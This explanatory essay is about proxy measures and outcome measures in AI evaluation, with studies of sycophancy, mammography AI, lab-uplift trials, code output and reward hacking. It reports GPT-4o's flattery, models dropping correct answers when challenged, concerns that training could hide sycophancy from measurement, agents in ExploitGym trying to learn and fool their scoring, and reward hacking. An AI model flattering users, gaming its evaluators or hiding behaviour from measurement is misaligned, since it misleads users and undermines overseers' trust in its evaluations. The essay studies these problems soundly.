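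The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't explain which evidence convinced it, so it is unclear whether the ratings had worsened or the company relied on other information.

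The added reward signal may not be the whole explanation. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote in a post that the update first went out with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites his post and argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely.

### What the testers noticed

The testers noticed something that the other checks missed, but their warning was vague. They knew OpenAI's rules for model behaviour well, and those rules explicitly discourage sycophancy, but they did not specifically warn about it. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone asking them to look for it. More testers with the same background and the same open-ended instructions might only have produced more vague warnings.

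One correct warning also doesn't show how reliable such warnings are. OpenAI has not reported how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of bad updates and 30% of good ones, only a quarter of their warnings will concern a bad update. Such a warning would justify an investigation, but would be weak grounds for cancelling a release without investigating first.

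The hands-on tests were useful because they did not depend on user ratings or a fixed answer key, so their errors were less likely to match those of the other checks. The disagreement was a sign that at least one measure was wrong. A reasonable next step would have been a targeted test, such as giving the model bad plans and mistaken beliefs and counting how often it endorsed them.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an imperfect proxy or a tester's judgement. It also planned to give spot checks more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The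 new tests cover sycophancy itself, and giving testers' judgement more weight may help catch faults that nobody has thought to measure.

### Measuring sycophancy since the rollback

OpenAI published its first detailed figures on sycophancy three months later, in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It had scored responses to conversations resembling real use for sycophancy, and had also used such a score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 (64% lower) and the GPT-5 reasoning model 0.040. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

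The second measurement is useful because it comes from real conversations and broadly agrees with the first. But both results may be wrong in the same way if they rely on the same definition of sycophancy or the same automated scorer. OpenAI had people check claims that its automated grader had assessed for factual errors, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. The section on sycophancy reports no such comparison. It also gives only the relative fall in real use, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy remained.

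Using the score as a reward creates another problem. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong post, accepts that making blatant sycophancy subtler is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that training against the behaviour may eventually teach a model to flatter people without their noticing. If that happened, s would fall along with the measured rate, and the score could not show whether the model was flattering people less or hiding it better. The published figures neither confirm nor rule this out.

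In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new test sets for related behaviour, including one for emotional reliance, with language models as graders. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and it reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

The August 2026 report on GPT-5.6 includes tests of emotional reliance in long conversations with simulated users, but has no separate section on sycophancy. OpenAI found no significant change in emotional reliance from the previous ChatGPT model. On self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%, but tests with real users showed no increase in bad responses. Both results could be right, because the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate the discrepancy.

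Averages can also hide where sycophancy occurs. Willison quotes Anthropic's 2026 analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude would disagree with the user and whether its praise was proportionate.

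A test for excessive praise may miss a model's tendency to give in to objections, and vice versa. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers challenged climate answers that 15 models had got right. All 15 abandoned a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More*, a Russian news report by Gubailovsky, describes a Stanford study which found that sycophancy had grown over the years, although almost half of the weaknesses it tracked had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. These results make it harder to treat sycophancy as solved, though they don't contradict OpenAI's figures, which compare particular models on the company's own measure.

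### Judging AI-written safety research

Shared errors would matter more if AI systems produced both the next generation of models and the evidence that those models were safe. Many researchers hope to automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, warn that automating it could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case for releasing a dangerous model, even if no AI system deliberately sabotaged the work (2026).

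The argument concerns "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment reveals about a model's behaviour in use. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests. Another such task is combining many results into one estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming.

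The second task can go wrong even if every result is sound within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming, but that all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model is initially as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper would certainly be reassuring if the model were not scheming, and would have a 20% chance of being reassuring if it were. If the papers were independent, ten reassuring results would lower the probability of scheming to about one in ten million. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would be reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The probability of scheming would then be just under 5%, and an eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change it.

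Looking for correlations between pairs of papers may not reveal the problem because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, groups of results can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. Suppose that three studies have four equally likely outcomes. Either none is wrong or exactly two are, which can happen in three ways. Each study is then wrong half the time and any two have uncorrelated errors, yet the majority is wrong 75% of the time, compared with 50% if all three were independent. The formula for correlated checkers describes the variance of an average, so it would not reveal this risk.

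Human research contains shared errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those in AI research may be harder to find:

- Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- AI agents may make mistakes that people don't expect, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.
- Agents often share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and training methods.
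- Agents can produce far more research, which puts reviewers under pressure and makes links between results harder to trace.
- Some future arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

To illustrate the first reason, suppose that a body of research contains 50 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 that they catch 10% of the time. The first review removes 50 errors, but 45 of the 50 that remain are the kind reviewers usually miss. A second review with the same catch rates would remove only about nine. If reviewers' approval is also the training signal, agents may learn to produce more of the errors that reviewers usually miss.

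Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, made a more optimistic case a year earlier in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which distinguishes research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which people judge whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data and what it predicts. Conceptual work, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, has no experiment or proof that could settle the question in time, so people have to judge it by thinking and arguing.

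Carlsmith places much alignment research in the second group, and scientists have a good record of evaluating such work. Alignment researchers also have advantages over biologists, since they can inspect a model's internal workings and run many experiments at computer speed. For example, if one team reports that training on insecure code makes a model misbehave more generally, another team can train a model to check the result. Carlsmith also expects companies to invest in better evaluation because they need it to automate other valuable work.

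The two positions overlap. Carlsmith agrees that conceptual research is harder to judge. He also agrees that a safety case, the overall argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual because someone has to combine varied evidence into an estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues accept that some research tasks have clear answers and that repeated experiments correct mistakes in many sciences. They object that a mistaken safety case may lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith raises the same concern about high stakes.

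Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues differ mainly over how far success on work that people can check supports trust in work that they can't. Carlsmith proposes training an AI system on easy problems, testing it on harder ones that people can still judge, and using the results to predict its performance on problems that people can't judge. He also suggests using automated experiments to improve "scalable oversight", methods in which AI systems help people evaluate difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly confirm the prediction for those problems. Dividing a large question into smaller ones may help, but someone still has to judge some of the parts and recombine uncertain, correlated answers, which existing methods do not do well.

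Carlsmith's case is persuasive for individual experiments that other teams can repeat with different methods. Bowkis and colleagues have the better argument about the final estimate of risk, because even many successful experiments don't show how many assumptions they share. However, their paper argues this without measuring how strongly errors in AI-written research are correlated or comparing them directly with errors in human research.

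Both sides suggest experiments that could narrow the disagreement. One is to plant mistakes in research and measure how many reviewers find with AI help. This would give a value of s for the planted mistakes, but reviewers might do worse on mistakes nobody thought to plant. Another is to give agents real research problems whose solutions appeared after their training data ended, and see whether people who don't know the solutions can use the agents to find them. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether agents can forecast sets of related events, which would measure how well they combine correlated evidence on questions whose answers eventually become known.

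## What can be measured instead of a proxy?

An outcome measure records the result people want, or at least something much closer to it than the usual proxy. Few measure the goal directly. For example, breast cancer screening is meant to help women live longer and healthier lives, and researchers can judge a screening method by several measures, some closer to that goal than others.

| Measure | When researchers know it | What it leaves open |
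|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | Soon after the scan | Whether those cancers would ever have caused harm |
| Cancers that appear between screenings | About two years later | Whether finding them earlier would have saved lives |
| Deaths from breast cancer | Many years later | Harm from unnecessary tests and treatment |
| Length and quality of life | Decades later | Very little, but hardly any trial could run long enough |

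Measures further down the table are closer to the goal but take longer to collect. They may also require studying more people, because the later events are often rarer.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A screening method that finds more cancers is not necessarily better. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms or death, and women gain nothing from having them treated. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports estimates of this overdiagnosis ranging from about 10% to more than 50%.

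Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, are more informative. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that they tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening. Their number should fall if a new method catches dangerous tumours that the old one missed, but stay the same if it finds only harmless ones.

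The two measures can give very different impressions. *Interval breast cancer rates for tomosynthesis vs mammography population screening* (Libesman, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies of tomosynthesis, a newer breast scan that reduces the overlap of tissue in the image. Tomosynthesis found about 24 more cancers per 10,000 screenings than ordinary mammography, but was followed by only about 3 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. In the studies that drew both groups from the same region and period, the reduction was 5.5 and statistically significant.

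*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to two groups and used interval cancers as the main outcome. In one group, AI software rated the risk in each scan and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low-risk scan and two read each high-risk scan. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

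| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so chance could easily explain the difference of 11 cases. This is weak evidence for ecancer's claim that AI reduced the rate. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% without adding false alarms, so it would be useful even if the interval cancer rate stayed the same.

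The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but every extra detection raises sensitivity, even detection of a harmless tumour. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and about a third from having fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers found at screening were probably dangerous ones that doctors would otherwise have found later, and some may have been overdiagnosed, but two years of follow-up cannot show which were which.

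The trial's organisers published detection figures for the first 80,000 women in 2023, but results for the better measure, interval cancers, did not appear until January 2026. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) praises the trial for going beyond detection rates, but notes that it did not evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. The trial also covered only one country, one AI system and one type of scanner, and its radiologists were fairly experienced.

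### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Randomised trials can also measure what AI enables people to do. By 2025 the leading language models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory methods and troubleshooting, which raised the concern that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. But a written test measures a model's answers, and a beginner still has to ask the right questions, recognise mistakes and carry out the work by hand.

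Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 76 of them internet access with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

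The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI helped most with growing cells, where participants could get usable step-by-step instructions. Even this difference fell just short of statistical significance. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows technique that is hard to put into words.

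Only nine people finished, so the trial could not measure the effect of AI precisely. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters had expected a factor of 2.25, which the trial does not rule out. The trial shows much more clearly that they overestimated how many people would finish, with or without AI.

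This evidence took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time to collect, and it still leaves much of the real risk unmeasured. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so the trial does not show whether a beginner could manage the whole process. It also tested models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

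### Code written and software released

Outcome data is easier to collect in software development, because developers' tools record each stage of the work. A developer saves a set of changes as a commit, then submits one or more commits for review as a pull request. After enough changes, the developers may publish a release, a numbered version for people to use.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared people who started using AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. The table adds together the effects of three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

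| Measure | Level after adopting the tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because independent agents can make commits but cannot publish releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

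Demirer and colleagues think that human work is the bottleneck. AI can produce code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it and decide what to release. Their model fits the pattern well but doesn't prove this explanation. They also didn't assign the tools at random, so developers may have adopted AI just as they were starting a busy period. To check, they ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker adopters' commits rose by 23% in the long run, compared with 109% for adopters of AI agents that work alongside the developer, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the effect.

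Released software may not be useful to anyone, so the researchers also looked at app stores. New apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which few of these measures would capture.

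*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) stops at an earlier stage. It studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly.

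Since the company had made the count a target, He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had inflated it, and found little evidence that they had. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces, and new features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. The researchers caution that none of these checks measures how much the extra code accomplishes.

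The two studies are compatible. Demirer and colleagues also found a large rise in pull requests, and most of the gain disappeared only at later stages. The steady rate of reversals is mildly reassuring about quality, but a team reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, so this measure can miss hidden faults and working code that nobody needs.

### Paid projects judged by people

Another approach is to give an AI system a job that a client might pay for and ask people whether they would accept the result. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers for *Remote Labor Index*, including the client's instructions, the necessary files and the finished product. After checking and filtering, they had 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours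 and cost $200.

Three people compare each AI product with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards, much as happened with the trained models in the earlier rubric experiments. They keep 230 of the projects private to prevent contamination.

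When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many products were incomplete or were damaged files, and a typical fault was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same announcement gave about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

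The judges' reliability matters more at these higher scores. Mazeika and colleagues reported that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but judges can often agree by chance when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. If they each accepted a random 41%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so a high agreement rate would now be much stronger evidence that the judges are reliable. The researchers expected agreement to fall as AI products became more sophisticated.

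Judging took an average of 11.4 minutes per project, or about 130 hours for three people to assess one AI system on the private set. That is far less work than a clinical trial, but a judge who spends 11 minutes on a building plan will miss faults that a builder would discover. The maintainers who reviewed AI-written code for SWE-bench Verified were closer to real clients, since they look after the projects the code was written for.

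The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see the result, such as improving a website's position in search rankings. A system could therefore score 100% and still be worse than people at much freelance work.

### Monitoring real use

Deployment monitoring examines the work a system does after release, through logs, complaints, automated scans and human review. It avoids the problem of systems behaving differently in tests and in ordinary use, because it observes ordinary use directly. How much it reveals depends on its coverage, meaning the share of the work checked, and on how many faults those checks detect.

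Coverage can change quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
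| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes tripled and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. The 68% review rate overstates how much people examined, since many reviewers approved a change without comment. Some of them may have read it carefully, but no one can tell from the records. Coverage is therefore a proxy for scrutiny, and a company that set a target for coverage might get more silent approvals.

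Bodkin and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that showed signs of it. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. Developers do not always disclose AI use, so the changes with no sign of it probably include some AI-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Neither study measured how many faults the reviewers missed.

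Incident investigation starts from a known failure and works back to its causes. It can reveal things that a count cannot. For example, the ExploitGym investigators found that most of the attacking agents were seeking information about how OpenAI would score them. But it cannot give a failure rate, because it examines only failures, and it misses any failure that nobody notices.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

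Some outcomes take so long to appear that people must make decisions before they can measure them. Cancer deaths are one example, and many researchers would like to count advanced cancers instead because these appear years earlier. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, asked how to tell whether advanced cancers are a trustworthy substitute.

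In their simplest model, screening helps only by moving some cancers from an advanced stage to an early one. Let P_a and P_e be the shares of people who would get an advanced or early cancer without screening, and F_a and F_e the chances of dying from each. If screening multiplies the number of advanced cancers by θ, the share of deaths it prevents works out as

(1 − θ) × P_a × (F_a − F_e) / (P_a × F_a + P_e × F_e).

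Suppose that screening prevents 15% of advanced cancers, so θ = 0.85. For breast cancer, they assume that early cancers are twice as common as advanced ones and kill 10% of patients, while advanced cancers kill 40%. Deaths then fall by 7.5%. For liver cancer, they assume that early cancers are nearly as deadly as advanced ones (85% against 95%), and deaths fall by less than 1%. The same improvement in the substitute can therefore mean very different improvements in the outcome, even when the substitute captures the whole effect of screening.

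Researchers usually test a substitute measure by checking whether the trials that improved it most also reduced deaths most. In simulations covering six types of cancer, Sasieni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 when preventing advanced cancers was the only way screening saved lives, and still 0.41 when screening reduced advanced cancers without saving anyone. That difference is too small to tell a good substitute from a useless one. The method also needs many completed trials, by which time researchers can look at deaths directly.

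The researchers recommend reasoning about causes instead. For example, the share of invited people who attend screening might predict lives saved across a set of similar trials, but it would not predict lives saved in a new trial where attendance was high and patients then waited too long for a diagnosis. The researchers suggest using a promising substitute measure to get early results, running other studies at the same time to test the assumptions behind it, and following the participants until the number of deaths is known. A developer could similarly release an AI product on early evidence and check later whether its users were better off, provided that any harm in the meantime would be limited and reversible.

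### Outcomes that are rare or catastrophic

Measuring rare outcomes requires very large studies. In the Swedish trial, fewer than two women in a thousand had an interval cancer. If AI reduces the rate by 12%, a trial would need about 570,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That is nearly 11 times as many as the Swedish trial had.

Researchers can get more information from a small study by counting events that come before the outcome. Hong and colleagues learned more from the 22 intermediate steps than from the nine people who finished, and aviation regulators study near misses for the same reason. But these earlier events are still proxies. The AI group in the laboratory got further than the comparison group on most steps, yet no more of its members completed the core tasks.

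Waiting for the outcome is unacceptable when it would be a catastrophe, such as an epidemic caused by an engineered virus. One alternative is to study a safe version of part of the process, as the laboratory trial did, but this is slow. The participants finished in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026. A company would have to delay each release by months to wait for a trial like this, or else get results only for a model it had already replaced.

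Such a study also lacks the final check that Sasieni and colleagues want for cancer screening, where researchers can eventually compare a substitute measure with the number of deaths. Nobody can check a measure of catastrophic risk this way unless the catastrophe happens, so confidence in it has to come from evidence about each step towards the harm and an argument that no important step is missing.

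## When is a flawed proxy still worth using, and with what safeguards?

Optimising a flawed proxy can still help people achieve the goal if they limit how hard they optimise and check the goal itself often enough to notice when improving the proxy stops helping. These limits are necessary because hardly any proxy stays safe under unlimited optimisation.

### Proxies that no policy can hack

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy is possible. They compared policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let G(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns by the true standard, and M(π) its average by the proxy. The proxy is hackable if the agent has two policies, π and π′, for which

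M(π′) > M(π) and G(π′) < G(π).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the goal.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom equally is not hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because cleaning one set of rooms never earns more than cleaning a larger set.

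This only works if the robot never acts at random. A policy that cleans the attic 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.1 from the proxy, while a policy that always cleans the kitchen earns 0. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though it cleans only a tenth of a room on average and the second cleans a whole one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use every policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Excluding policies with low proxy scores, or very random ones, does not help.

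If the agent must instead choose from a finite list of policies, at least one imperfect proxy is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies must not all lie on one line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action in each state. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, so the one a developer has written may still be hackable.

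The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts pairs of policies that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if the robot could in principle solve climate change instead of washing dishes, though this is not a practical concern. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard too restrictive and proposes counting a case as reward hacking only when the true reward falls below some threshold. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how often hacking will happen, but it does show that developers can't rely on the proxy alone. Skalse and colleagues advise them to restrict the available policies or limit optimisation, and to test the trained policy before using it.

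### What happens to the qualities a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that cover only some of the things people value. In its main example, a website's recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The goal G is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy M counts only revenue and engagement.

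The table shows one possible path, assuming that no quality can fall below zero, that revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and that the system always treats the two rewarded qualities alike and the two omitted ones alike.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy M | Goal G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
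| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because the website had neglected revenue and engagement. Later it does harm, and the last 0.14-point gain in the proxy score lowers the score on the goal by almost 1.9 points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every quality omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise a quality that the proxy includes. They also prove that the damage has no limit if pushing any quality far enough in either direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quality can fall far enough. The argument assumes that the proxy never changes, that optimisation runs to the end and that all the qualities compete for the same resources. If maintaining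 a quality uses none of those resources, reducing it would not improve the proxy score.

Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions for unlimited damage are too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose that people value happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can fall below zero, and resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to x of about 4.25 and y = 0. If both start at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. The resource limit and the goal are the same in both cases, but in the second, beauty reaches zero before its loss outweighs the gain in happiness. The conditions are also too strong because they exclude any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can plainly fail in such cases.

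Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. Some quality that the proxy omits must currently be above its minimum, and every achievable state where that quality is at its minimum must be worse than the present. If both requirements are met, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. The condition holds when happiness and beauty both start at 3, but not when both start at 2. It does not establish how soon the harm occurs, and the model does not include strategic behaviour.

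Neth also measures the loss from using a proxy, which helps to decide when one is worth using. The best achievable total in the example is 6.64, and maximising happiness falls about 2.4 short of it. If finding and pursuing the true goal would reduce the total by more than 2.4, the proxy is the better choice. Maximising happiness beats doing nothing from a start of 2 but not from a start of 3. Partial optimisation can be better still. From a start of 2, raising happiness to 4 and leaving beauty alone uses all the resources and brings the total to 6.

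A small error in the proxy can still cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that is correct except that it gives a small reward for an intermediate step towards the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes about 100 rounds, while waiting at the intermediate step earns 5 points a round. The agent averages about 1 point a round by pursuing the goal and 5 by waiting, so it waits forever.

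### Do bad metrics help or mislead researchers?

Research fields face a similar choice. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) argues that alignment research suffers from having no agreed measure of progress. People who design training algorithms know which number they want to raise, but in alignment, newcomers are unsure what to work on, and a few prominent researchers decide which directions look promising.

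Marks's proposed measure comes from auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden flaw and an AI agent tries to find it. Repeating the game with different tools shows which ones raise the agent's success rate. In an early comparison at Anthropic, where Marks works, tools for inspecting the model's internal workings and searching its training data were the most useful.

In the comments, the researcher Richard Ngo replied that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. Ngo argued that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. If physicists after Galileo had all worked to raise some number, they would not have known which number would lead to later discoveries. Marks agreed about bad metrics but thought that this one could be good if researchers developed it properly. They therefore disagreed mostly about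 whether anyone understands alignment well enough to choose a measure.

Other commenters were more sympathetic but questioned the details. Ryan Greenblatt worried that planted flaws would differ from the most dangerous real ones, partly because current models are bad at hiding their aims. Fabien Roger expected most tools to find a given flaw either nearly always or hardly ever, which would make small changes in the success rate unimportant. Marks acknowledged that only one good test existed for open-ended audits, and that building the flawed model for that test had taken 8 to 12 person-months.

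Marks also suggested testing auditors on flaws that nobody planted, such as the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. This is the most convincing part of the proposal because it would compare the proxy with something closer to the goal. Until such comparisons exist, the success rate is useful for testing tools, but it is risky for a whole field to adopt it as a target.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. Benchmark results have also influenced funding and research. In 1987 leading AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods on an American military research agency's speech test,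 which helped to bring on a long decline in funding. In 2012 a neural network clearly won on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, which revived interest in the approach behind today's models.

A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. A researcher who had used the old benchmark to choose between two methods would usually have picked the better one.

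A flawed benchmark still ranks models correctly when its error affects them all about equally. Contamination often affects them unequally, because one developer's model may have memorised more answers than another's. Even a correct ranking can't show whether the best model is good enough to release. Hardt's argument is therefore stronger for using benchmarks to compare research methods than for using them to judge whether a product is safe.

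### Private and refreshed tests

In *Building less-flawed metrics*, David Manheim (2023) advises designers to first agree on the goal and work out what causes it, then imagine how people might game each candidate metric, and set a date for reviewing the one they choose. He also advises them to consider using the metric only for feedback. British schools adopted a phonics test to find children at risk of struggling to read, but it soon became a way of grading teachers and schools.

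Keeping a test private protects it from contamination. Manheim adds that people who know the goal but not the metric still have a reason to pursue the goal. People gradually infer the metric as they see results, so secrecy works best for a test that is used once and then replaced, like a new exam each year.

The ImageNet experiment shows that a refreshed test can reveal inflated scores, though some of the drop in scores may have come from the new images being slightly harder. Keeping a test private doesn't correct for luck or narrow coverage, and it may not discourage gaming, since the ExploitGym agents tried to fool a check they had only imagined.

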